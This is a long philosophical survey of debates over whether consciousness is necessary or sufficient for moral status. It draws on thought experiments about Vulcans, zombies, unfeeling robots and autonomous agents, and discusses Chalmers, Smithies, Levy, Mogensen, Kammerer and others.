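Quinn thought that Radioman lacked the belief that turning on radios would achieve something good. Smithies objects that small children and animals can act rationally on their desires without beliefs about value. And if Radioman came to believe for no reason that turning on radios was worthwhile, he would be no better justified than before. If he had good grounds for the belief, the justification for his action would come from those grounds through the belief. Smithies thinks that pleasure can end this regress. If the thought of a cold beer pleases you for its own sake, you already have some reason to walk to the shop, and you don't need a further reason for being pleased.

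The conclusion creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that Vulcans matter because they have desires but that zombies don't matter. If pursuing a goal is enough for having a desire, then zombies have desires too, since they could pursue the same goals. If desire requires a capacity for pleasure, then neither zombies nor Vulcans have desires. Smithies thinks that no plausible account of desire will attribute desires to Vulcans but not to zombies.

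His argument therefore threatens the strong thesis that consciousness is both necessary and sufficient. His premises would explain why consciousness is necessary, but anyone who accepts them has to give up the claim that any consciousness is sufficient. To keep both claims, a defender of the thesis has to reject his premises and either explain necessity another way or leave it unexplained.

### Judging that something matters

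Chalmers rejects the hedonic constraint firmly and the resonance constraint more tentatively. He is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has at least some reason to do so, even if it isn't an especially good one. More importantly, he thinks Vulcans are not much like Radioman. A Vulcan scientist runs an experiment because she judges that it will advance science and that advancing science is important. Her action makes sense given her goal, even though reaching it will not please her.

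He also thinks the regress argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to beliefs about mathematics. People can justify those by appealing to self-evident starting points, intuitions or coherence with their other beliefs, and it's unclear why these couldn't also justify the belief that science is important. He also cites neuroscientific researchers who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that separate brain systems produce them, so that each can occur without the other. This evidence supports the claim that a Vulcan could have motivation, but not the claim Smithies disputes, that its motivation would give it justifying reasons.

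Chalmers doesn't fully escape the dilemma about zombies. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that zombies may have desires of the same unfeeling kind. His intuition is that such desires are enough to give a conscious being moral status but not a zombie, though he says his views about zombies are unsettled. He suggests this is because consciousness allows other things to have value for a being. On this view, knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires may be worth more than the experiences that accompany them, but they can be genuinely meaningful only to someone who is conscious. Chalmers calls this explanation speculative, and Smithies had already objected that a similar proposal in Chalmers's earlier book assumes what it needs to explain.

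Chalmers suspects that the simple blob, if it were sufficiently rational, would find its flashes of brightness attractive, but he doesn't insist that the blob matters morally. If it doesn't, he would grant moral status to any being with conscious feelings of pleasure or pain, conscious thought or conscious agency. This would include Vulcans and pure thinkers, but he would have to give up the claim that every kind of experience is enough.

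Luke Roelofs proposes a view between those of Smithies and Chalmers. According to *motivational sentientism*, a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that present it with reasons for action. Pain does this by making some response seem called for, and a conscious judgment that science is important may do it too. Roelofs argues that a being in such a state could sincerely ask for help, if it were able to ask, and that others can take on its reasons by empathising with it. A blob that sees only brightness would have no such reasons, and so nothing to ask for.

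Smithies points out that Roelofs doesn't settle which kinds of consciousness can motivate, so Vulcans matter under motivational sentientism only if something other than pleasure and displeasure can motivate. Chalmers thinks something else can, and he considers the view much more tenable than affective sentientism, but he worries that it excludes pure thinkers. They may not be clear counterexamples, since a being that spends its life on mathematics presumably wants to think about mathematics. Chalmers imagines a thinker with no such desire, only a brute disposition to think, but he isn't sure this is possible. Motivational sentientism accommodates most people's sympathy for Vulcans without requiring sympathy for blobs. But it is incompatible with the strong thesis, because it implies that some kinds of experience aren't enough to matter morally.

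### A welfare level of zero

Van der Deijl argues that bare experience is enough, rejecting the assumption that a welfare subject must be able to have good or bad things in its life. If there is something it is like to be a creature, the argument goes, then being that creature must be good, bad or neutral. On this view, a creature whose experience is always neutral has a welfare level of zero, while a robot that feels nothing has no welfare level.

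Van der Deijl calls beings whose experience contains nothing good or bad for them *Neutrals*, and imagines that you can either install a module that makes a robot conscious for the first time or give a Neutral a therapy. Either one would give the recipient a wide range of experiences, pleasant on balance. Van der Deijl thinks it would be unfair to pass over the Neutral, who is already a subject of experience, to create a new subject. Before the robot receives the module, it has no sake for which anyone could act.

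Lee defends a similar view by comparing welfare to electric charge. A photon can't have a positive or negative charge, but it has a charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. Likewise, a being that can never have anything good or bad in its life may have a welfare level of zero rather than none at all. Lee calls this being Zero and considers the objection that it can't be a welfare subject because it can't become better or worse off. But neither can Happy, a being whose only possible experience is a single state of pleasure, and Happy is plainly doing well. Lee then imagines a line of creatures that runs from the happy to the unhappy, with Zero in the middle. All the others are welfare subjects, and Lee sees no compelling reason to exclude Zero.

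An opponent might have such a reason, because Zero is the only creature in the line that feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Lee concedes that Zero is neither obviously a welfare subject nor obviously not one, and recommends accepting the verdict of whichever theory best handles the clearer cases. On that approach, beings like Zero can't independently support the claim that having any experience is enough to matter morally.

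The idea of a zero level exposes a gap in Smithies's argument. Railton's remark is about what is good *for* someone. A person could agree that nothing is good for a being that is indifferent to everything, and say that this is why its welfare level is zero. Smithies needs the stronger claim that such a being isn't a welfare subject at all. He thinks this claim is independently plausible, but van der Deijl and Lee have given reasons to doubt it.

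Even so, on their view, a permanent Neutral's moral status may make no practical difference. Van der Deijl's example is persuasive partly because the therapy would improve the Neutral's life. If no therapy were possible, nobody could benefit or harm the Neutral, and a painless death would deprive it of nothing good.

### Does moral status come first?

The accounts so far have tried to explain moral status in terms of consciousness. Gough reverses this with the *moral option*, on which a being's moral status helps determine whether it is conscious. If nothing can be conscious without moral status, then consciousness is sufficient for moral status.

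Gough's main evidence is the scientific dispute over whether fish feel pain. The two sides agree on many facts, including that fish have an internal state that helps them avoid injury, responds to painkillers and changes their behaviour for a long time afterwards. They disagree about whether fish feel this state, and Gough thinks the disagreement depends on how closely a fish must resemble a human to count. Some researchers say they choose their criteria to reflect the function of pain, which is to avoid damage. Yet one of their tests is whether a fish will give something up to get a painkiller, which doesn't protect it from damage and may even expose it to more. Gough concludes that they are really looking for signs that the state is bad to be in, and that moral considerations therefore help to set the standard for consciousness.

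Moral facts could help explain what makes a being conscious in two ways, which Gough illustrates with teapots. Whether an object is a teapot may depend only on physical features like its shape and resistance to heat, while human customs explain why those features count. Similarly, the features that make a fish conscious might be entirely non-moral, even if moral facts explain why those features count. Alternatively, the fish's moral status might be part of what makes it conscious. Gough leaves both possibilities open.

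However, the fish dispute has a more ordinary explanation. It is bad to feel pain, so a fish's willingness to give something up for relief would be good evidence that it feels pain, even if moral facts played no part in making it conscious. And scientists who agree about how fish behave may disagree about what they feel because behaviour is inconclusive evidence of feeling.

The moral option doesn't support the whole of the strong thesis. Gough denies that consciousness is necessary for moral status and thinks, for example, that people in comas have it and that rainforests may. The sense in which consciousness is sufficient is also rather weak. Gough grants that a *passive perceiver*, which has rich perceptual experience but no interests or pleasant or unpleasant feelings, appears to make no moral demands on anyone. The perceiver differs from an unconscious system because any unpleasant state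 it came to be in would matter directly.

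## Can a being that feels nothing matter morally?

A philosophical zombie talks, makes plans and keeps its promises, but it feels nothing. If it matters for its own sake, experience isn't necessary for moral considerability. Chalmers allows the zombie to be an exact physical copy of a human, a copy that only works or behaves the same way, or the closest thing to a human that could exist without experience. He imagines that you have to choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley takes.

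Suppose a conscious human is on one trolley track and a zombie is on the other. If you should save the human, consciousness adds moral weight to the features they share, but if it makes no difference which one you save, it adds none. Chalmers firmly believes you should save the human.

If there are five zombies on the second track, many people, though not all, still think you should save the human. Chalmers shares this intuition, though less strongly. It suggests that zombies don't have full moral status, because five ordinary humans would outweigh one.

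The final case has a chicken on one track and a planet of humanlike zombies on the other. Saving the chicken would suggest that zombies have no moral status, while saving the planet would suggest that they have at least some. Chalmers finds that people are widely divided, and his own intuitions are "quite unclear".

Only the last choice bears directly on necessity. Someone who saves one human over five zombies may still think that a zombie matters a tenth as much as a human. The last choice is hard to interpret, though. In practice, Chalmers would kill the chicken, partly because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter. He says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. By the same reasoning, a planet of eight billion zombies would count as much as eight million chickens, so someone could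 save the planet while being 99.9% sure that zombies don't matter at all.

His discomfort may instead arise because intelligence, rationality and agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness. Many people also think that trees matter a little in their own right, and if a tree does, a zombie presumably does too. Chalmers concludes that there is a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal, but a weaker one that it is necessary for full or even partial moral status.

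In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan imagines a distant planet inhabited by robots that evolved naturally. They have families, friends, nations, music and politics, and they make plans and act on them. Scientists have established that they feel nothing. A visitor from Earth catches a small robot and is about to cut it open to see how it works when its mother runs up and begs for its life. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* quotes Kagan's verdict that destroying the child would be "morally horrendous". It also quotes the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who thinks you would have to be seriously confused to believe that you could harm "a collection of metal plates" this way. Levy sides with Kagan and suspects that the visitor would wrong the robot child almost as much as a human one. Because philosophers react so differently to the example, it can't settle whether experience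 is necessary for moral considerability.

### Can things go well for a zombie?

The main argument for necessity doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to robots:

1. A being matters for its own sake only if it is a welfare subject.
2. A being is a welfare subject only if it is conscious.
3. Therefore, a being matters for its own sake only if it is conscious.

Chalmers finds both premises plausible but not obvious. The second would be easy to explain if only pleasure and pain could make a life better or worse. But if friendship, knowledge or satisfied desires can also improve a life directly, as the experience machine suggests, defenders of the premise have to explain why these goods couldn't improve a zombie's life.

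Levy thinks a zombie could have most of the things philosophers list as ingredients of a good life. It could achieve things, govern itself, have friends and satisfy many of its desires. Charles Siewert objects that some desires are desires to feel something. When he wants the sun on his cheeks, he wants the feeling of warmth, and a zombie with the same desire could never satisfy it. Levy replies that everyone has desires they can't satisfy, such as his own desire to play football for Arsenal. Siewert's objection may even help Levy. If satisfied desires are what make a life go well, a zombie with a frustrated desire is doing badly in at least one respect, and is therefore a welfare subject.

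Friendship may be good for you only if you feel some warmth towards your friends, but Levy suggests that this warmth needn't be conscious, and cites two disorders. People with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, apparently because they no longer have the usual response of familiarity. People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces but still have this response. They can't use it to work out who is in front of them, which suggests that it isn't conscious. This may show that people can respond to a familiar face without feeling anything, but it doesn't show that such a response is part of what makes friendship worth having.

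Kriegel defends the second premise by adding a reward to Siewert's imagined operation. God offers to let you achieve everything you want, including great works of philosophy or music, if you give up all experience. Kriegel might accept for the sake of the people who would enjoy the works, but he thinks his life would then have no value for *him*. He considers this no better than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy wonders whether this reaction is peculiar to our time, because the heroes of Homeric Greece prized lasting glory above life and might have accepted the offer for their own sake.

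The offer also tests only whether people would give up their own experiences. They can dread becoming a certain kind of being without thinking that such beings lack moral status. Chalmers, for instance, would never agree to become a Vulcan, but he still thinks Vulcans matter about as much as humans.

One could also defend the premise by denying that zombies have beliefs or desires. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* considers Smithies's argument that a state counts as a belief only if it can be rational or irrational, which depends on whether it would survive critical reflection. Smithies argues that such reflection requires introspection, which requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that a system could monitor and report its own states without feeling anything. There is also evidence that humans draw unconscious inferences and rationally adjust their beliefs and actions without introspecting.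 If so, a zombie's beliefs could be rational too.

### Aims as a source of welfare

In *Agential value*, Delon accepts that only welfare subjects matter morally but denies that welfare subjects must be conscious. On this view, an event can be good for a being because it promotes the being's aims or because it exercises the being's agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. An agent therefore has interests that others can promote or thwart, whether or not it feels anything. Delon argues that we can conceive of beings that feel nothing but whose lives contain things that are good or bad for them, and that if such beings exist, it would be wrong, for their own sake, to treat them in certain ways.

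*Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* quotes a similar view from Kagan, who thinks the robots matter because they are agents in the full sense and have ambitions for how their lives will go.

Delon's argument depends almost entirely on its first step. A chess program pursues checkmate, so a lost game thwarts its aim in some sense, but few people think that losing is bad *for* the program. Delon doesn't want to count ordinary computers, or every living thing, as welfare subjects, and so needs a kind of agency that the robots have and the program lacks. Kagan's remark suggests one, since the robots have ambitions for their own lives and not just an objective that somebody gave them. But a defender of the second premise can reply that these ambitions are only a more complicated version of the program's aim. The robots' behaviour wouldn't refute this, because both sides already agree on how the robots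 behave.

Shepherd appeals to the good things that an unfeeling life might contain. In one example, you could clear a field for a mediocre music festival by exterminating the creatures that live there. Perhaps this is permissible if they are like snails and feel nothing. But if the unfeeling creatures also rear their young, form lasting relationships and carry out long-term plans, Shepherd leans towards protecting them. If experience is necessary for moral considerability, however, neither kind of creature has any more moral claim on you than a rock does.

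Shepherd also imagines an unfeeling helper like Klara, the "artificial friend" who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The helper has a limited lifespan and wants to use it to give certain people a chance to succeed. Shepherd thinks it would be wrong to obstruct the helper arbitrarily, because of the moral quality of its goals. This example is less persuasive than the one about the field, because the people it wants to help would also lose their chance, and we may be objecting on their behalf.

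### Respect for a being without welfare

Mogensen rejects the first premise, that only welfare subjects matter. The argument starts from Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The *morality of humanity* concerns being humane, and it gives us reasons to promote the welfare of people and animals. The *morality of respect* limits what we may do to rational agents because they have the authority to run their own lives, even if they run them badly. Many animals seem to come under the morality of humanity alone. Mogensen asks whether a being could come under the morality of respect alone.

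The candidate is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She is autonomous because she meets the following conditions:

- She can reflect rationally on what to do and act on her conclusions.
- Her reflection involves judgments about what is good or what she ought to do. These are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately.
- She is good at finding out about the world, her options and their likely consequences.
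- Nobody has manipulated her in the past in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind.

Mogensen claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient for autonomy. Someone who acts from passion and against their own better judgment might be autonomous too.

Nothing on the list requires Artemis to have emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. But Mogensen argues that a being without any of these can't be a welfare subject, because no one can be completely indifferent to what is good for them. One apparent counterexample is Stan, a burnt-out lawyer who believes he would be better off in a small town near his family but feels nothing at the prospect. Mogensen thinks Stan is still disposed to like small-town life and that exhaustion is hiding this. If Stan were full of energy and still became glum whenever he visited, his belief would be wrong.

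Some philosophers think certain things are good for you however you feel about them. Mogensen replies that Artemis might lack these goods too. Perhaps only living things can flourish by developing their nature, and Artemis may be a robot. Perhaps knowledge requires outright belief, and she has only degrees of confidence. The argument needs only one possible autonomous agent without welfare, so it can succeed even if these details seem contrived and another robot could easily have outright beliefs. Mogensen admits that some proposed goods are harder to rule out, such as the power of rational self-government itself.

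We can wrong people by interfering in their lives even when they benefit, so Mogensen sees no reason why a wrong should require a possible harm. Artemis might therefore be wronged even if nothing can harm or benefit her. We can also wrong people by overriding choices that aren't about their own welfare. Suppose your housemate is a vegan for moral reasons, and you secretly add a little meat to her lentil stew because you think she needs the protein to look after her sick mother. You have wronged her, although neither her reason for avoiding meat nor your reason for adding it concerned her own welfare. This example counts against the objection that we respect people's choices only so that they can pursue their own idea of a good life.

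Mogensen also asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry. If it wouldn't, their autonomy is a good explanation. Autonomy would also help explain why killing a person against their will seems about equally wrong whether they are happy or depressed.

If Mogensen is right, the welfare argument for necessity is unsound, but its conclusion may still be true. Artemis feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant, but she might be conscious in other ways. The huckleberry case is adapted from one that Chalmers designed for conscious beings. Anyone who imagines Artemis consciously weighing her options hasn't imagined a being that merits respect but has no conscious experience.

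Mogensen is cautious about whether autonomy could exist without consciousness. Some scientific theories of consciousness suggest that it couldn't. According to *global workspace theories*, information becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to the mind's many specialised systems. Without such a store, a mind might have no unified point of view from which to govern itself. According to *higher-order theories*, a being's state is conscious when the being has another state that represents it, and an agent seems to need something like this to question its own desires. But autonomy may not require everything that these theories require for consciousness. For example, an agent might have a unified point of view without having specialised systems to unite.

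Both kinds of theory reduce consciousness to a way of processing information. Mogensen thinks the most promising argument that doesn't assume such a reduction is one that links consciousness to rationality. People with *blindsight* can guess reliably about objects in a part of their visual field where they have no visual experience, yet they don't seem to be justified in believing the objects are there. If only conscious experience can justify beliefs about the world, a zombie's beliefs about the world would never be justified, and it wouldn't be rational enough to be autonomous. Consciousness could then be necessary for moral considerability without being good for anyone. It would be necessary for welfare on some theories and for autonomy on others.

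If autonomy can exist without consciousness, a defender of necessity might say that it merits respect only in conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this resembles prejudice, because interfering with the same capacity in the same way would wrong one being but not another. But the comparison works only if experience is as irrelevant to the wrong as skin colour is, and defenders of necessity think it is highly relevant.

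Whether an autonomous being has welfare also affects what we owe it. Someone who needs money for medicine has some claim on our help, but someone who wants money to donate to their church has no such claim, even if they care more about the church than about their health. Artemis might therefore be entitled to non-interference but not, in the same way, to help.

### Could unfelt states do the same work?

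Levy argues that many arguments for the moral importance of experience beg the question. His argument relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, and *access consciousness*. A state is access conscious if a being can use its content in reasoning, speaking and acting. A zombie has no experiences, but its states could be access conscious. According to Levy, philosophers often credit experience with a moral role that access consciousness could play just as well.

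Kriegel and Diane O'Leary argue that experiences are private, since only you can have yours, and that this gives you a special dignity or authority over your body. Levy answers that if you silently think about giraffes, nobody else knows, whether or not the thought feels like anything. Brain scanning may one day make such thoughts less private, but it could do the same to experiences. Siewert and O'Leary also argue that each person's stream of experience is irreplaceable, but Levy sees no sense in which your experiences are yours and your unfelt thoughts aren't.

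Siewert suggests that you are answerable for an unplanned remark only if you experience endorsing it. Levy imagines Donald, whose conscious experience comes and goes although he otherwise thinks normally. Donald makes a series of racist remarks, all in character, and stands by every one. It would be absurd to hold him responsible for some of the remarks and excuse the others because his experience had lapsed. Levy concludes that endorsement depends on a person's attitude to what they say, not on how the attitude feels.

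Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they do. She thinks it would be much better for him to be aware of their success. But her example compares a prisoner who knows about his children with one who doesn't. A fair test would compare two prisoners who both know, only one of whom feels anything at all. Many people would still rather be the one who feels, but the value of knowledge wouldn't explain that preference.

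Levy's objections show that these arguments don't establish that experience is needed, but they don't show that access consciousness is enough. Levy also reads Kriegel, Siewert and O'Leary as explaining something narrower than why experience is necessary for any moral status, namely why we may not sacrifice one person for the greater good of others. They can accept that a tree has some moral status without this protection.

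Shepherd doubts that anyone is in a position to judge that unfeeling minds contain nothing of value. People usually approach the question by considering what is valuable in their own minds and asking whether a zombie would have it. But they can introspect only on their conscious states, so when they imagine a mind without consciousness, they see nothing valuable and infer that nothing valuable is there. You might reply that your own unconscious desires don't bother you when they go unsatisfied. Shepherd quotes Peter Carruthers's answer that conscious people identify with their conscious desires, so their unconscious desires seem not to be theirs. They could therefore be wrong to deny that frustrating their unconscious desires harms them.

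This argument undermines one reason for believing that consciousness is necessary for moral considerability, but it doesn't support the opposite view, because introspection can't show whether an unfelt desire has value. Shepherd's conclusion is therefore only about policy. A person can believe that consciousness is necessary and still support some protection for beings that might matter for other reasons, especially when a mistake would be serious.

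Shepherd applies this to a rule that Jonathan Birch proposed for animal protection laws. Birch would protect an order of animals if sound experiments had found a credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Shepherd would also look for capacities that might matter without sentience. The same approach could affect research on DishBrain, a system of living neurons connected to a grid of electrodes. The neurons showed signs of learning from feedback in a simulation of the video game *Pong*. People debating policy on lab-grown neural tissue tend to focus on whether it could become conscious, and may overlook the significance of agency.

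### If experience is a physical process

Levy and Shepherd take no position on the nature of experience. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, assumes materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of physical processes, and argues that experience is therefore probably not especially important to morality.

*Strong illusionism* is the materialist view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Shepherd points out that anyone who accepts both this view and the claim that phenomenal consciousness is necessary for moral status has to conclude that nobody in our world has moral status. Most people are more certain that their children matter than of any theory of consciousness or moral status, so an illusionist has a strong reason to reject that claim.

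A materialist can instead say that experience exists and is a physical process. Kammerer thinks this view must also involve some illusion, because experience doesn't seem physical to the person who has it. Kammerer offers two arguments against basing moral status on experience understood in this way.

The first is about *indeterminacy*. Suppose that human consciousness consists in making information available throughout the brain. Rabbits have a process that resembles ours in some respects but not in others. Human introspection can't settle whether it is similar enough to count as consciousness, and rabbits presumably don't introspect. Even someone who knew everything about both brains might find no fact that settled it. People would then have to decide whether to call rabbits "conscious", but it seems wrong for a rabbit's moral status to depend on how we choose to use a word.

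The second argument is about *justification*. People are confident that pain is bad because they can see that it is by attending to their own pain. But if introspection misleads them about what pain is, they have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters. Kammerer concludes that our conviction about pain loses its special authority, not that pain has no value or disvalue. The conviction becomes one moral impression among others, many of which have turned out to be wrong, such as Immanuel Kant's conviction that masturbation was very bad in itself.

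Kammerer suggests that ethics could rely on desires instead. An animal's pain would be bad because the animal wants it to stop. Scientists can study desires by their effects, so there should usually be a fact about whether an animal has them. On this account, an unfeeling being with desires could matter morally. Kammerer acknowledges that someone who thinks experience is something beyond physical processes can avoid both arguments.

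In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung tries to answer both arguments without giving up materialism. Dung says the indeterminacy argument assumes *type-B physicalism*. On this view, experience is physical, but our concept of it is neither physical nor functional, so we can coherently imagine a physical copy of a human without experience. A *type-A physicalist* thinks our concept already describes experience by what it does or by its physical features. That description can help determine which process the concept refers to. Similarly, people picked out water as a clear, odourless liquid, and their word referred to H₂O before anyone knew its chemistry.

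Dung accepts that some borderline cases would remain, but thinks that any other physical basis for moral status, including preferences and rationality, would have them too. Moral obligations may also lack sharp boundaries. Perhaps you ought to give $10 a month to charity but needn't give a million, and the obligation doesn't end at any particular cent.

This seems a good reply to the claim that any indeterminacy is fatal. It is less clear that the indeterminacy would be limited, because that depends on type-A physicalism, which is highly controversial. Dung recommends rejecting type-B physicalism partly because giving up the moral importance of experience would be harder. Kammerer could object that the moral importance of experience is itself in dispute, so it can't help us choose between theories of mind.

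On justification, Dung observes that materialists already trust introspection about some things, such as whether one is in pain. Introspection misleads people when it presents experience as non-physical, but the judgment "I am in pain" is neutral about what pain is. Dung thinks the judgment that pain is bad is neutral too, because it amounts to "Whatever this is, this is really bad", which could be true of a physical process.

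If Dung is right, you can trust your judgment that your pain is bad, but you may not be able to tell from it which feature makes the pain bad. When you burn your hand, you have an unpleasant sensation and urgently want it to stop. The judgment "This is really bad" is consistent with the theory that the feeling matters and with the theory that the frustrated desire matters. Dung doesn't need to choose between them, because he defends only the claim that some experiences are morally relevant and takes no position on whether anything else is. So even if his argument against Kammerer succeeds completely, it leaves open whether a being that feels nothing could matter morally.

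### Imagining a zombie

A type-A physicalist can't accept the zombie choices when the zombie is an exact physical copy of a human. If being conscious just is having certain physical or functional features, such a copy has experiences, and it makes no sense to stipulate that it doesn't. Kagan's robots may still be coherent, because they aren't physical copies of anyone and consciousness might require something that only brains have. But a reader who doubts that consciousness requires any such thing may not believe that the robots feel nothing, even though Kagan stipulates it.

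Kagan's wording makes the story harder to believe. Kriegel, quoted in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, complains that the description is full of words for experience. The mother pleads "desperately", her claims are "angry" and her pleas are "emotional". Readers would also expect a human parent who behaved this way to be afraid, and may assume that the mother is too. Shepherd's own examples have this problem too. One of the zombies in the paper says that it is "enjoying" a sunset, and the unfeeling helper in Shepherd's earlier article "desperately" wants to finish its work.

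Luke Roelofs argues that any empathy with a zombie must rest on a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings that they lack. In reply, Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* introduces zombified Vulcans, which have no experiences and don't pretend to. They ask us to consider their plans and values, just as a conscious Vulcan would. Shepherd can't find a good reason to respond to the conscious Vulcan's request and ignore the zombified Vulcan's. Zombified Vulcans make no false claims about their feelings, but we may still picture them sincerely hoping that we will say yes, and it's difficult to picture sincere hope without imagining some feeling.

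Descriptions can also mislead in the other direction. Kriegel calls the robots metal plates, which makes it easy to forget that they have friends and write music. One could describe a human family just as reductively, as a collection of cells.

A more neutral version of Kagan's story would use only words that apply to beings both with and without experience. In that version, the larger robot steps between the visitor and the smaller robot. It says that it built the smaller robot, has taught it for years and has plans for its future, and it offers everything it owns in exchange for the smaller robot's release. Some readers will now find it easier to let the visitor proceed, which suggests that the desperate pleading in the original had influenced them. Others will still object, and they may believe that agency is enough for a being to matter or still suspect that the robots can feel.

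## Does agency count for more once a being can feel?

Someone who thinks zombies don't matter at all may still think that planning and reasoning make a conscious being matter more. The no-contribution claim rules out the second view, because it implies that two beings who can feel exactly the same things and differ only in agency matter equally.

### A blob and a Vulcan

Chalmers discusses two beings that feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant: a simple blob, borrowed from Smithies, that only sees flashes of brightness, and his own Vulcan, which thinks, plans and acts. He thinks killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human, but he isn't sure that the blob matters at all. If the Vulcan does matter more, pleasure and pain can't be the reason.

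The two beings differ in their experiences as well as their agency, so agency may not explain Chalmers's verdicts. The Vulcan has experiences of working through a problem and carrying out a decision, and Chalmers thinks these experiences make the Vulcan matter morally. A defender of the no-contribution claim can therefore accept his verdicts on both beings. Comparing the two shows at most that some experiences matter for reasons other than how good or bad they feel.

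He tentatively proposes that any consciousness brings partial status but only conscious thought brings full status, which fits this reply. The blob would have partial status and the Vulcan full status. A pure thinker that never acts would also have full status, so full status doesn't require outward action, felt or unfelt.

Chalmers admits that neither half of the proposal is obvious. For example, it implies that if rats consciously think about which way to turn in a maze, they matter as much as people. He says he might need to add further conditions for full status if there is evidence of conscious thought in animals. Long-term planning and rational self-government are natural candidates. But adding a condition that doesn't concern what a being can experience would mean giving up the no-contribution claim.

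### Agency without the feeling of agency

A proper test would compare beings with the same experiences but different agency. Levy's example of Donald provides the opposite comparison, because his experience lapses while his thinking carries on as usual. Like Semler's argument about moral agency, the example suggests that agency may not require the feeling of agency. But it doesn't show whether agency adds moral weight when experience stays the same.

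One way to build the right pair is to imagine two blobs whose only experiences are the same flashes of brightness, and give one of them unfelt agency. The first only drifts about, while the second rears its young, keeps its promises and spends years building a shelter, without feeling any of this. A rock is about to fall on them, and you can save only one. If the no-contribution claim is true, the second blob's plans don't make it matter more than the first.

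Chalmers speculates that consciousness allows other things to have value for a being. If so, agency might count only when combined with experience. The flashes might make the builder's projects valuable to it, although the same projects would be worth nothing to a zombie. But the flashes have nothing to do with the shelter. If a zombie's shelter has no value for the zombie, it's hard to see why an occasional flash of light would change that. Someone who feels strongly that you should save the builder may feel that way because they think its projects would matter even without the flashes.

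We could instead remove the agency but keep the feeling of it. Imagine a Vulcan whose experiences are a playback of another Vulcan's day. It seems to her that she is choosing and running an experiment, but she can't choose or run anything. People who think she matters less than the other Vulcan must care about agency itself, much as people who refuse to enter the experience machine care about real achievement.

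This Vulcan may still have some agency, though. Consciously judging that an experiment has failed may just be a case of judging, which is a mental act. To remove that too, we have to imagine the feeling of a judgment without the judgment. This may be impossible if consciousness consists in making information available for reasoning and action, because beings with the same experiences would then have to share much of their agency. The no-contribution claim would be harder to refute on such a theory, but only because it would apply to fewer pairs of beings.

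### The same pain in different minds

McMahan asks whether a given amount of suffering matters more in a person than in one of his unconnected individuals, which have no memory, desires or agency. Peter Singer answers that "pain is pain". David DeGrazia likewise can't see how intelligence could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. McMahan agrees that pain often does more damage in a person's life, since it interrupts work and thought and may have effects that last for decades. But even setting these effects aside, he finds it hard to believe that we have no stronger reason to spare the person from pain.

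He suggests that the badness of the suffering gives us one reason to help and the sufferer's status gives us another. Suppose an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If only badness counted, you should help the unconnected individual. But if the person's status doubles the weight of their suffering, it counts as 180, and you should help the person.

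McMahan is less confident when the other sufferer is an ordinary animal. He once had kidney stones, and the pain was so severe that he could hardly think. He imagines a dog or a chimpanzee in the same state, and a stranger who can relieve only him or the animal and tosses a coin to decide. If the animal won, McMahan doubts that he could complain in good faith that his higher status entitled him to relief. He still leans towards thinking that the animal's pain matters less, though not much less. He believes that status affects how wrong it is to kill a being, and he sees no fundamental difference between our reasons not to kill and our reasons not to cause pain.

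These comparisons match the sufferers' pain but not everything else they can feel. A person can also feel grief, pride and wonder, so someone who thinks only experience counts could say this wider capacity gives the person higher status. People also have memory and self-awareness, which unconnected individuals lack. If the person's pain does matter more, agency is only one of several possible reasons.

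### Mice, mantis shrimps and people

Levy thinks that humans usually matter more than mice, and argues that experience can't explain why. He considers the view that every conscious being is inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice it to benefit others. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view it would be wrong to set traps around a grain silo, even if only a few mice would die and many people depended on the grain.

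If beings instead matter more when their experience is richer, we can't be confident that humans matter most. Mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-detecting cell, compared with our three, and platypuses can sense electric fields. An animal may also suffer more intensely than a human patient because it can't understand that its pain will soon be over. The same measure would rank some humans above others. Levy reports that his own experiences seem rather faint, so he might matter less than people with more vivid experiences.

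Shepherd tries to avoid ranking people in this way by pointing out that experiences vary along many dimensions. A composer may get more out of a Debussy étude than a child does, but the child's experience of play may be purer than anything the composer can still feel. Shepherd concludes that comparisons are rarely appropriate. Levy replies that things can vary along many dimensions and still be comparable. The advantages may also go together, since people who hear more in music may be keener to study it. And if we couldn't compare experiences, we couldn't use them to rank humans above mice.

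Levy is therefore tempted by the view that experience and cognition contribute separately to how much a being matters. Hurting someone may be wrong because they can feel pain, while frustrating their plans may be wrong for some other reason. However, his argument works only for people who already believe that humans matter more than mice. It also assumes that if experience explains the difference, the overall richness of that experience is what matters. On Chalmers's proposal, a human could matter more than a mantis shrimp because she consciously thinks, no matter how many colours the shrimp sees. Levy could still ask why the feeling of thinking should matter more than the thinking itself.

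In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan defends the ranking by arguing that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should matter more unless there is some special reason why it shouldn't. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's book *How to Count Animals*, reports that for Kagan both agency and the capacity for well-being raise a being's status. So if two animals had the same capacity for well-being, the one with more agency would matter more.

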